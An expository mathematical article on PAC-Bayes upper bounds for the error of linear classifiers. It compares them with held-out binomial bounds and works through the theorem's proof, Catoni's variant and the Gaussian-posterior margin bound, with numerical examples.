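# PAC-Bayes upper bounds on the error of linear classifiers, and how to use them with held-out estimates

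## True error, observed error and the held-out bound

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on a classifier's error rate on new data, computed using only the examples that trained the classifier. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which describes guarantees that hold with a stated probability and to within a stated accuracy. "Bayes" refers to a pair of probability distributions over classifiers, one fixed before anyone looks at the data and one chosen afterwards. The more the chosen distribution differs from the fixed one, the higher the limit. David McAllester published the founding theorem in 1999, and the limit takes a simple form for linear classifiers. An older and simpler method is to set some examples aside, count the classifier's mistakes on them and convert the count into a limit. A PAC-Bayes bound is worth computing only where it adds something to that held-out limit.

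### Classifiers, sources and errors

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of predicting from a student's marks on five assignments whether the student will pass the exam. Each mark gets a weight, and the classifier predicts a pass if the weighted total exceeds a threshold. The input is a vector $x$, the weights form a vector $w$, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the prediction is $\operatorname{sign}(w \cdot x)$. Appending a constant 1 to every input turns the threshold into another weight, so the student classifier has six weights.

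The theory assumes that every example, past and future, is drawn independently from a single unknown probability distribution $D$ over pairs $(x, y)$, called the source. The source may be noisy, so two students with identical marks can get different results. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independent draws from $D$ the only assumption in the framework that nobody can verify. Rain forecasts for well-separated days come close to satisfying it, but forecasts for consecutive days do not. If the teacher rewrites the exam, the source has changed and none of the numbers below apply.

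The true risk of a classifier $c$ is the probability that it errs on a fresh example from the source:

$$R(c) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(c(x) \neq y\big).$$

We cannot observe the true error because we don't know the distribution $D$, but we can compute the empirical risk $k/m$, where $k$ is the number of errors on a sample of $m$ examples.

If the classifier is chosen independently of the sample, its empirical risk equals its true risk on average, because the examples in the sample are interchangeable with future ones. Choosing the classifier on that same sample breaks this symmetry. Seldin gives the example of predicting from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. Suppose there are $2n$ students, the learner sees a sample of $n$, and it may pick any table from IDs to answers. It can pick one with zero training error. But at least half the students are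 not in the sample, and on those the table does no better than random guessing, so its true risk is at least one quarter. A linear classifier with six weights has far less freedom than a lookup table, but its training error is too low for the same reason.

Held-out examples restore the symmetry because they play no part in choosing the classifier. If a teacher tries two classifiers on a test set and keeps the better one, that set has helped choose the classifier, so it is not held out, even if it is called a test set.

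### What kind of number a bound is

Suppose the student classifier makes 6 errors on 300 held-out students. The empirical risk, 0.02, is an estimate of the true risk and may be above or below it. An upper confidence bound is a value that the true risk exceeds only if the sample is misleading. The user decides in advance how much probability to allow for that, and this probability is the confidence parameter $\delta$. Setting $\delta = 0.05$ gives a 95 per cent upper bound. No bound below 1 is certain to hold, because any classifier with a true risk below 1 has some chance, however small, of getting all 300 students right. Sterkenburg (2023) observes in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that one can never rule out drawing an unrepresentative sample, so any guarantee can at best be probabilistic.

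The probability $\delta$ describes the procedure for computing the ceiling. If many teachers each drew their own held-out set and computed a ceiling with $\delta = 0.05$, at most 5 per cent of the ceilings would be too low. Once the 300 students are drawn, the ceiling either holds or does not, so 5 per cent is not the probability that this classifier's true error is above its ceiling. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people often make this mistake.

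Theorists also call these bounds "worst-case" or "distribution-free", meaning that they hold for every possible source, not for every input. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, construct two linear classifiers that show the difference. Both treat a string of $d$ bits as a pair of binary numbers, the left half and the right half. One outputs 1 when the left number is greater than or equal to the right, the other only when it is strictly greater. On uniformly random strings they disagree with probability $2^{-d/2}$, about one in a million for $d = 40$. So if "greater or equal" is the correct rule, the "strictly greater" classifier has a true risk of about one in a million on these strings and will pass almost any held-out test, yet it is wrong on every one of the roughly one million strings whose halves match. If a source produced only matching halves,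 the classifier's true risk would be 1. The held-out bound would still be valid, because the held-out strings would come from that source and the errors would be counted.

### Inverting the binomial tail

For a classifier chosen without the held-out examples, each example is a coin toss that comes up "error" with probability $R$. If a coin has bias $p$, the probability of $k$ or fewer errors in $m$ tosses is the binomial tail

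$$\mathrm{Bin}(m,k,p) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} p^j (1-p)^{m-j}.$$

For a fixed count this probability shrinks as $p$ grows. With 6 errors in 300 it runs as follows.

| True risk | Probability of 6 or fewer errors in 300 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.61 |
| 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.039 | 0.051 |
| 0.05 | 0.007 |

A true risk of 0.05 is possible but would make the observation a freak. The held-out bound is the largest true risk under which the observation still has probability at least $\delta$:

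$$\overline{\mathrm{Bin}}(m,k,\delta) = \max\{p : \mathrm{Bin}(m,k,p) \geq \delta\}.$$

Langford's test set bound guarantees that, for every source and every classifier, the true risk is at most this number with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the held-out set. To prove it, fix the true risk $R$. The number is too low exactly when the observed error count $k$ satisfies $\mathrm{Bin}(m,k,R) < \delta$. Let $k^*$ be the largest such count (if there is none, the bound cannot fail). The bound fails exactly when $k \le k^*$, which has probability $\mathrm{Bin}(m,k^*,R) < \delta$.

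For 6 errors in 300 and $\delta = 0.05$, the ceiling is 0.0391, nearly twice the estimate. The same inversion underlies the Clopper–Pearson interval, and *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives that interval's limits as quantiles of a beta distribution. The one-sided ceiling is the $1-\delta$ quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $m-k$, here 7 and 294. Statistics packages have a function for this quantile, so you don't need to search for the ceiling.

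This upper bound is as tight as such a bound can be. At a true risk near 0.0391, six or fewer errors occur about 5 per cent of the time, so any smaller upper bound for six errors would fail more than 5 per cent of the time at some true risks. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, describe the binomial bound as tight among test set bounds for errors that count 0 or 1, and *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends always using it in that case. Bowyer and colleagues, however, find the exact interval too wide on average and prefer the approximate Wilson interval, which performs well in their simulations. Here the one-sided Wilson limit is 0.038, but at a true risk just above that it fails nearly 6 per cent of the time. The Wilson limit is a sensible error bar, but anyone who wants the 5 per cent to hold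 for every source needs the exact limit.

### Simpler formulas, and one to avoid

When the classifier makes no held-out errors, the tail is just $(1-p)^m$, and setting it equal to $\delta$ gives the exact ceiling, which *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) writes as

$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}\right) \;\leq\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

If a classifier makes no errors on $m$ held-out examples, its true error is at most about $3/m$ with 95 per cent confidence, since $\ln 20$ is about 3.

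For other counts Langford derives looser formulas from the Chernoff bound, $\mathrm{Bin}(m,k,p) \leq e^{-m\,\mathrm{kl}(k/m \,\|\, p)}$ for $p > k/m$. The exponent contains the binary kl, a measure of how different two coins are:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\,\big(\ln q - \ln p\big) + (1-q)\,\big(\ln(1-q) - \ln(1-p)\big).$$

Setting the Chernoff expression equal to $\delta$ yields a ceiling on the true risk through $\mathrm{kl}(k/m \,\|\, R) \leq \ln(1/\delta)/m$. Since $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)$ is never less than $2(p-q)^2$, one can loosen again and solve by hand:

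$$R \leq \frac{k}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The price of convenience, for 300 held-out examples and $\delta = 0.05$:

| Form of the bound | 0 errors | 6 errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact binomial inversion | 0.0099 | 0.039 |
| Binary kl (Chernoff) | 0.0099 | 0.046 |
| Square root | 0.071 | 0.091 |

The square-root bound is loose at low error because it does not account for how little the number of held-out errors varies when errors are rare. With no observed errors, making the held-out set four times as large reduces the exact bound to about a quarter of its value, but the square-root bound only to half.

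Many people use none of these and report the estimate plus or minus two standard deviations, treating the error count as if it followed a bell curve. For 6 errors in 300, this gives an upper limit of 0.036, while the exact limit with 2.5 per cent in the upper tail is 0.043. With zero errors, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the true risk were known exactly. A classifier with a true risk of 0.005 makes no errors on 300 examples about 22 per cent of the time, and the interval then excludes the true risk. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, with 100 test questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, nominal 95 per cent intervals of this type contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time.

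### Bounding the error on the training data itself

Held-out examples cannot be used to train the classifier. Langford notes that for some pairs of learning algorithm and problem, adding them to the training set would reduce the true error from 0.5 to 0. Losing them rarely matters with many thousands of examples, but it matters a great deal with the samples of 30 to 60 that Foong and colleagues study. The held-out part of such a sample is also too small to give a tight bound. If a classifier makes no errors on twelve held-out examples, the 95 per cent upper bound on its true error is still 0.22.

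So it would be useful to have a ceiling computed on the training examples, with an honest correction for having chosen the classifier on them. The simplest is the Occam's razor bound. Before seeing any data, write down a list of classifiers and give each one a weight $P(c)$, with the weights summing to at most 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier on the list satisfies

$$R(c) \leq \overline{\mathrm{Bin}}\big(m, k_c, \delta P(c)\big),$$

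where $k_c$ is its number of errors on the $m$ training examples. To prove it, apply the held-out bound to each classifier separately with the smaller allowance $\delta P(c)$. The probability that at least one of these bounds fails is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound), and that sum is at most $\delta$. Seldin describes $\delta$ as a "confidence budget" that the weights divide among the classifiers. Because the bounds hold for the whole list at once, they hold for whichever classifier the training procedure picks, by whatever rule.

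With equal weights, the correction grows only logarithmically with the number of classifiers. For a thousand classifiers and 6 training errors in 300, the allowance drops from 0.05 to 0.00005 and the ceiling rises from 0.039 to 0.072. The weights can also favour classifiers with short descriptions, which is where the name comes from. Langford tested a version for decision trees, with weights that depend on the sequence of choices the learning algorithm makes. On some of the smaller datasets it beat a held-out bound that used a fifth of the data, and it was never vacuous (too large to be informative).

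The method fails for linear classifiers with real-valued weights because there are uncountably many of them, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many. A smooth prior, such as a Gaussian over $w$, gives each single weight vector probability zero. The allowance $\delta P(c)$ is then zero, and the upper bound on the true error is 1.

Computers store weights in finitely many bits, so the list is finite in practice. For this reason, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) ties the weight $P(c)$ to the storage space of the trained model. For the student classifier, six weights of 32 bits give $P(c) = 2^{-192}$, and 6 training errors in 300 yield a ceiling of 0.42. With a hundred weights, the ceiling exceeds 0.99. The classical alternative, Vapnik–Chervonenkis analysis, counts the distinct ways linear classifiers can label a finite sample. The version in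 Seldin's textbook gives a ceiling of about 0.94 for the same six weights and 300 examples.

The union bound is loose for similar classifiers because it adds up the probabilities that each one's bound fails, as if no two bounds ever failed on the same sample. Langford remarks that if all the classifiers on a list were identical, the ordinary held-out bound would apply with no correction. Linear classifiers whose weight vectors point in almost the same direction come close to this case. They label almost every example alike, so a sample that makes one look too good nearly always does the same for the other. PAC-Bayes theory avoids much of this double counting by giving weight to whole regions of similar classifiers instead of to single ones.

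## The PAC-Bayes theorem and its proof

Putting weight on a whole region of similar classifiers requires a probability distribution over classifiers. PAC-Bayes theory uses two such distributions, a prior and a posterior, and bounds the error of a classifier that predicts by drawing from the posterior.

### Prior, posterior and Gibbs classifier

A prior $P$ is a distribution over classifiers that does not depend on the sample, which is the only condition Catoni (2007) places on it in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*. In the student problem, for example, the sum classifier predicts a pass when the total of the five marks is high enough, and the last-mark classifier uses only the fifth mark. A teacher with no view on which is better can give each a prior probability of one half, so $P = (0.5, 0.5)$.

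A posterior $Q$ is any distribution over the same classifiers, and it may depend on the sample in any way. Suppose the sum classifier misclassifies 6 of 300 students and the last-mark classifier misclassifies 24. The teacher might then choose $Q = (0.9, 0.1)$.

The Gibbs classifier draws a classifier from $Q$ for every prediction. For each new student the teacher's Gibbs classifier uses the sum classifier with probability 0.9 and the last-mark classifier with probability 0.1, so two students with identical marks can get different predictions. Its true and empirical risks are the averages

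$$R(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}\,R(c), \qquad \hat R(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}\,\hat R(c),$$

where $\hat R(c) = k_c/m$ is the empirical risk of a single classifier. Here $\hat R(Q) = 0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.08 = 0.026$.

The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, but PAC-Bayes theory restricts them less. A Bayesian prior expresses a belief about which classifier is right, and Bayes' rule determines the posterior. If the teacher assumed that the right classifier errs on 5 per cent of students, the 18 extra errors of the last-mark classifier would multiply the odds against it by $19^{18}$, about $10^{23}$, and the Bayesian posterior would put almost all its weight on the sum classifier. In PAC-Bayes theory the teacher can choose posterior weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for any reason or none. Langford, Seeger and Megiddo, in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging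 Classifiers*, make no assumption about how a learning algorithm arrives at its weights, so their results cover many algorithms.

The conclusions also differ, because a Bayesian conclusion is only as reliable as its prior. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, describes the aim of PAC-Bayes as letting users put domain knowledge into a prior, as a Bayesian would, while proving a guarantee that holds even if the prior is wrong.

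### The KL divergence

The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}\,\ln\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}.$$

For a continuous family of classifiers, $Q(c)$ and $P(c)$ are densities. For the teacher, the KL divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 = 0.37$ nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the teacher example gives 0.51 nats. It is infinite if $Q$ gives weight to classifiers that have zero weight under $P$.

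A useful special case is a posterior that is simply the prior cut down to some region $A$ of classifiers and rescaled to add up to 1. Inside $A$ the ratio $Q/P$ is $1/P(A)$ everywhere, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \ln\frac{1}{P(A)}.$$

If the region is one classifier $c$ from a list, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/P(c))$, the same penalty as in the Occam's razor bound. If it is one weight vector under a Gaussian prior, $P(A)$ is zero and the KL divergence is infinite. With a uniform prior over a thousand classifiers, the KL divergence is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats for a posterior on one of them and $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ nats for a uniform posterior over five hundred. So the bound improves if many classifiers do about equally well on the sample and the posterior covers them all. Catoni uses the region of all classifiers that label the training sample as the trained classifier does. The Gibbs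 classifier then has the same empirical risk as the trained one, and the KL divergence is finite if the region has positive prior probability.

### The theorem

Fix a prior $P$ and a confidence parameter $\delta$. Then, for every source $D$,

$$\Pr_{S\sim D^m}\left(\text{for all } Q:\;\; \mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\big\|\,R(Q)\big) \leq \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}}{m}\right) \geq 1-\delta.$$

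The lowercase kl on the left is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, whose parameters are the Gibbs classifier's empirical risk and its true risk. The user can compute everything on the right-hand side, and if that side is small, the two risks must be close.

Because "for all $Q$" is inside the probability, the inequality holds for every posterior simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample. We can therefore compute the bound for a thousand posteriors and keep the one with the lowest, without dividing $\delta$ among them. The same search on a held-out set would invalidate the guarantee unless we divided $\delta$. Langford finds it somewhat surprising that covering every $Q$ requires no more than the extra $\ln(m+1)/m$ term.

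For the teacher, $m = 300$, $\hat R(Q) = 0.026$ and the KL divergence is 0.37. With $\delta = 0.05$ the right-hand side is 0.030, which gives an upper bound of 0.085 on the true risk. If the teacher had started from a prior that strongly favoured the wrong classifier, $P = (0.01, 0.99)$, the KL divergence from this prior to the same posterior would be 3.8 and the bound would rise to 0.100, though it would still be valid. If the prior had given the sum classifier zero probability, the KL divergence would be infinite and the bound would be 1, which is valid but uninformative.

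With only two classifiers, the Occam's razor bound is a better choice than this theorem. With a weight of one half on each classifier, it bounds the error of the sum classifier by 0.043, while the PAC-Bayes theorem gives 0.076 for a posterior wholly on that classifier. Part of the difference comes from replacing the exact binomial tail with the Chernoff bound, which alone would raise 0.043 to 0.050, and the rest comes from the term $\ln(m+1)$. The theorem becomes useful when there are too many classifiers to list.

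In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, McAllester (1999) proved guarantees for an arbitrary prior on an arbitrary space of classifiers. He then proved a theorem that covers all posteriors, with a square root instead of the binary kl. Its journal version came out in 2003, but by 2002 Seeger and Langford had already tightened the theorem to a binary-kl version, and Seeger had found a much simpler proof. The statement above appears in Langford's 2005 tutorial.

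### The proof

Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2009), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers*, prove a general theorem from which this one and its relatives follow. Their route has four steps. The quantity to follow is

$$f_S(c) = m\,\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(c)\,\big\|\,R(c)\big),$$

which is large when the sample $S$ misrepresents the classifier $c$.

**Average over samples.** Take one classifier with true risk $R$ strictly between 0 and 1. It makes $k$ errors with the binomial probability, and writing out the kl for $k$ errors gives

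$$e^{f_S(c)} = \left(\frac{k/m}{R}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-k/m}{1-R}\right)^{m-k}.$$

Multiply by the probability of $k$ errors and add up over $k$. The powers of $R$ and $1-R$ cancel, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}_S\, e^{f_S(c)} = \sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^{k}\left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right)^{m-k} = \xi(m).$$

This sum does not depend on the classifier or on the source. Each term is the probability of exactly $k$ heads in $m$ tosses of a coin with bias $k/m$, so no term exceeds 1, and since there are $m+1$ terms, $\xi(m) \leq m+1$. For $m=2$ the sum is $1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5$. (If $R$ is 0 or 1, the empirical risk always equals the true risk and the average is 1.)

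**Average over the prior, then apply Markov's inequality.** Let $Z_S = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim P}\,e^{f_S(c)}$. This is a single number for each sample, and its average over samples is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P}\,e^{f_S(c)} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_S\,e^{f_S(c)} \leq \xi(m).$$

Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its average with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

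$$Z_S \leq \frac{\xi(m)}{\delta}.$$

We can swap the two averages only because $P$ does not depend on $S$. The proof uses this independence only here, and fails without it. Recall the lookup table from student IDs to birthday parity, and suppose that it fits 100 students perfectly while its true risk is one quarter. If we choose the prior after seeing the sample and put all its mass on this table, then $Z_S = (4/3)^{100}$, about $3\times 10^{12}$. This happens for every sample, so the average of $Z_S$ far exceeds 101. If the posterior equals this prior, the KL divergence is zero, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.073 on a true risk of 0.25.

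**Change of measure.** $Z_S$ is an average over the prior, but the theorem concerns the posterior. For any $Q$, rewrite the average with the weights $Q$ and take logarithms:

$$\ln Z_S \;\geq\; \ln \mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}\,e^{f_S(c)}\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}\,f_S(c) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

The first inequality holds with equality unless $Q$ leaves out some of the classifiers that $P$ includes. The second is Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. This step produces the KL divergence. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) traces the general result to Donsker and Varadhan, and the finite case to Kullback.

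We can check the inequality with two classifiers. Let $f_S$ be 5 for the sum classifier and 1 for the last-mark classifier, and let the prior give each probability 1/2. The left side is $\ln\frac{e^5+e}{2} = 4.33$. The right side is $4.6 - 0.37 = 4.23$ for $Q = (0.9, 0.1)$, and $5 - 0.69 = 4.31$ for $Q = (1, 0)$, which puts all its weight on the sum classifier. The maximum of the right side over all $Q$ is 4.33, at $Q = (0.982, 0.018)$.

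This step is an inequality about averages that holds for each sample and every $Q$. The only random event in the proof is the one in Markov's inequality, and it does not depend on $Q$, so the theorem holds for all posteriors at once.

**Jensen's inequality again.** Combining the last two steps gives, for all $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}\; m\,\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(c)\,\big\|\,R(c)\big) \leq \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{\xi(m)}{\delta}.$$

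The left side is an average of divergences, while the theorem bounds the divergence between the averages. The binary kl is jointly convex in its two arguments, so the divergence between the averages is at most the average divergence. Dividing by $m$ and replacing $\xi(m)$ with $m+1$ then gives the theorem. The convexity step loosens the bound only slightly when the classifiers in the posterior behave alike. If the teacher's two classifiers had true risks of 0.03 and 0.10, the average divergence would be 0.0020 and the divergence between the averages would be 0.0019.

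### The logarithmic term

The term $\ln(m+1)$ has no obvious meaning, and Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, asks whether it is needed. Langford's proof of the same theorem gives one interpretation, based on the probability that a fixed classifier would make the same number of errors on a second sample as on the first. The average of this probability's reciprocal over first samples is $m+1$, because each of the $m+1$ possible error counts contributes exactly 1.

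Maurer shows that $\xi(m)$ lies between $\sqrt m$ and $2\sqrt m$ for $m \ge 8$. The theorem therefore holds with $\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)$ in place of $\ln((m+1)/\delta)$, which roughly halves the part of the logarithm that depends on $m$. Maurer measures the gain by the failure probability. With 10,000 examples, a bound that could fail one time in 100 by an older version of the theorem fails less than one time in 10,000 by the newer version.

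Because the sum is at least $\sqrt m$, calculating it more carefully cannot remove the term. Markov's inequality is the loosest step in the proof. Maurer constructs a posterior for which the two Jensen steps are almost tight, and concludes that removing the term would take a completely different proof.

Maurer also extends the calculation to losses that take any value between 0 and 1, such as a partial penalty for a near miss. This works because the average of $e^{f_S}$ for such losses is no larger than for losses that are always 0 or 1 and have the same mean. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) uses this to state the theorem for losses between 0 and 1.

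### Inverting the binary kl

To get a ceiling on the true risk, write $b$ for the right-hand side of the theorem and find the largest true risk that it allows:

$$R(Q) \leq \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\big(\hat R(Q),\, b\big) = \max\big\{p : \mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\big\|\,p\big) \leq b\big\}.$$

The crossing point has no closed formula, but bisection finds it easily because the binary kl increases steadily from 0 without limit as $p$ rises from $\hat R(Q)$ towards 1.

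Take 1000 training examples, an empirical Gibbs risk of 0.04, a KL divergence of 32 and $\delta = 0.05$. Then $\ln(1001/0.05) = 9.90$ and $b = (32 + 9.90)/1000 = 0.0419$. A few trial values:

| Trial true risk $p$ | $\mathrm{kl}(0.04\,\Vert\,p)$ |
| --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.0253 |
| 0.12 | 0.0396 |
| 0.123 | 0.0419 |
| 0.15 | 0.0640 |

The upper bound on the true risk is 0.123, about three times the empirical Gibbs risk. It is 0.119 to three digits with either Maurer's constant or the exact value of $\xi(1000)$, about 40.3. The choice of constant hardly matters at this sample size because the KL divergence dominates. The binary kl also rises as $p$ falls below 0.04, so the same inequality gives a lower bound of 0.006 on the true risk without increasing $\delta$.

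### The square-root form

The binary kl satisfies $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) \geq 2(p-q)^2$, the inequality that gave the simple held-out formula. Substituting it into the theorem gives a ceiling in closed form:

$$R(Q) \leq \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

McAllester proved the first bound of this form, with slightly larger constants. Its numerator has $\ln m + 2$ instead of $\ln(m+1)$, and its denominator is $2m-1$. On the same numbers, the formula above gives 0.185, McAllester's bound gives 0.188, and the binary kl gives 0.123.

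What the square root gives up depends on the empirical risk. With $m = 1000$, KL 32 and $\delta = 0.05$ throughout:

| Empirical Gibbs risk | Binary-kl form | Square-root form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.041 | 0.145 |
| 0.04 | 0.123 | 0.185 |
| 0.40 | 0.544 | 0.545 |

Near one half the two agree. At low risk the square-root form is loose for the same reason as its held-out counterpart.

Other closed formulas lose less. Alquier lists one by Thiemann and colleagues that holds for any number $\lambda$ between 0 and 2:

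$$R(Q) \leq \frac{\hat R(Q)}{1-\lambda/2} + \frac{b}{\lambda(1-\lambda/2)}.$$

This bound follows from the binary-kl form by algebra alone, so it holds for all $\lambda$ simultaneously, and the user may choose the best $\lambda$ after seeing the data. With $b = 0.0419$ and $\hat R(Q) = 0.04$, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.74 and the upper bound is 0.153.

### Catoni's form

The proof needed only two facts about the binary kl. It is convex, and the average of its exponential is under control. Germain and colleagues therefore state the theorem for any convex function $\mathcal{D}(q,p)$ that compares an empirical risk $q$ with a true risk $p$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$,

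$$\mathcal{D}\big(\hat R(Q), R(Q)\big) \leq \frac{1}{m}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P}\,e^{m\mathcal{D}(\hat R(c),R(c))}\right)\right].$$

Choosing $\mathcal{D}(q,p) = 2(q-p)^2$ gives the square-root form directly. The binary kl is at least as large as this function, so the average inside the logarithm is again at most $\xi(m)$.

The other choice that matters makes the average exactly 1. Fix a positive number $C$ and let

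$$\mathcal{D}(q,p) = -\ln\big(1 - p\,(1-e^{-C})\big) - Cq.$$

For a classifier with true risk $p$, the number of errors $k$ is binomial, and the average of $e^{-Ck}$ is $(1-p+pe^{-C})^m$. The first part of $\mathcal{D}$ contributes the reciprocal of the same number. The product is 1 and the logarithmic term disappears. Solving for the true risk gives Catoni's bound:

$$R(Q) \leq \frac{1}{1-e^{-C}}\left\{1 - \exp\left[-\left(C\,\hat R(Q) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{m}\right)\right]\right\}.$$

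It holds for all posteriors at once, but only for the one value of $C$ that the user fixed before seeing the sample. On the running numbers the choice matters a good deal:

| $C$ | Ceiling |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.402 |
| 0.3 | 0.177 |
| 1 | 0.114 |
| 3 | 0.151 |

Depending on the choice of $C$, the bound can be below the binary kl's 0.123 or far above it. The usual remedy is to fix a grid of values in advance and divide $\delta$ among them. A grid of ten values that includes $C=1$ gives 0.118 here, which is still below 0.123. Catoni uses an infinite grid whose values grow geometrically, with slowly shrinking shares of $\delta$. According to Alquier, a geometric grid adds only a term of order $\ln\ln m$, which for large samples is less than the $\ln(2\sqrt m)$ in the binary-kl form.

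Germain and colleagues prove that the largest value of Catoni's $\mathcal{D}(q,p)$ over all $C$ is $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)$, provided $q \leq p$. So Catoni's bound with the best possible $C$ is the binary-kl bound without its logarithmic term. The binary-kl bound includes that term because it does not require choosing $C$ beforehand. Catoni's form is also easier to minimise. For fixed $C$, the posterior with the lowest bound minimises $C m \hat R(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, a weighted sum with a known minimiser (a Boltzmann distribution), whereas the binary-kl bound on the error is not an explicit function of $\hat R(Q)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$.

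Foong and colleagues investigated whether any other function $\mathcal{D}$ gives a strictly better theorem than the binary kl. According to Alquier's summary, apart from the logarithmic term, no choice seems to give a smaller bound on average.

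## The bound for linear classifiers with Gaussian weights

To apply the theorem to a linear classifier, we need a prior and a posterior over weight vectors for which we can calculate both the KL divergence and the empirical Gibbs risk. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (Langford and Shawe-Taylor, 2002) showed that Gaussian distributions make both calculations short. The derivation below follows the slightly different version in Langford's 2005 tutorial.

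### Two Gaussian distributions

Under the prior $P = \mathcal{N}(0, I)$, the weights are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and no direction is favoured over any other. A result that Langford and Shawe-Taylor prove partly justifies this choice: the only distributions with independent weights and no favoured direction are Gaussians centred at zero with equal variances.

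For the posterior, take the weight vector $w$ that some learning algorithm has produced and shrink or stretch it to length 1, giving $u = w/\|w\|$. This loses nothing, as Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues (2012), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors*, point out, because the threshold is zero and the length of $w$ has no effect on the sign of $w \cdot x$. Then choose a scale $\mu > 0$ and let

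$$Q_{w,\mu} = \mathcal{N}(\mu u, I).$$

A classifier drawn from this posterior has weights $\mu u$ plus independent standard normal noise on each weight. If $w = (3, 4)$ and $\mu = 2$, the centre $\mu u$ is $(1.2, 1.6)$, and a typical draw might be $(0.5, 2.3)$.

### The KL divergence

The two densities have the same normalising constant, so the logarithm of their ratio at a weight vector $v$ is

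$$\ln\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)} = \tfrac12\|v\|^2 - \tfrac12\|v-\mu u\|^2 = \mu\, u\cdot v - \tfrac12\mu^2.$$

Under the posterior, $u \cdot v$ has mean $\mu$. Averaging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_{w,\mu}\,\|\,P) = \mu^2 - \tfrac12\mu^2 = \frac{\mu^2}{2}.$$

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. Langford's proof shows why by rotating the coordinates until one axis points along $w$. The prior is unchanged by rotation, and the posterior equals the prior on all the other axes, so those axes add nothing to the KL divergence.

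### The empirical Gibbs risk

Fix one example $(x, y)$ and draw $v = \mu u + z$ from the posterior, where $z$ is the noise. The classifier $v$ errs when $y\,v\cdot x$ is negative, and

$$y\,v\cdot x = \mu\, y\,u\cdot x + y\,z\cdot x.$$

The first term is a constant. The second is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\|x\|$. After dividing by $\|x\|$, an error happens when a standard normal variable falls below $-\mu\gamma$, where

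$$\gamma(x,y) = \frac{y\,w\cdot x}{\|w\|\,\|x\|}$$

is the normalised margin. It is the label times the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the example, so it lies between $-1$ and 1 and is negative when $w$ misclassifies the example. Writing $\bar F(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, the probability of an error is $\bar F(\mu\gamma)$. Averaging over the training examples gives

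$$\hat R(Q_{w,\mu}) = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \bar F\big(\mu\,\gamma(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

We can check this with the two weights above. The example $x = (1, 0)$ with label $+1$ has normalised margin 0.6, and the formula gives $\bar F(1.2) = 0.115$. A drawn classifier gets this example wrong exactly when its first weight is negative. That weight is normal with mean 1.2 and variance 1, so the probability of an error is also 0.115.

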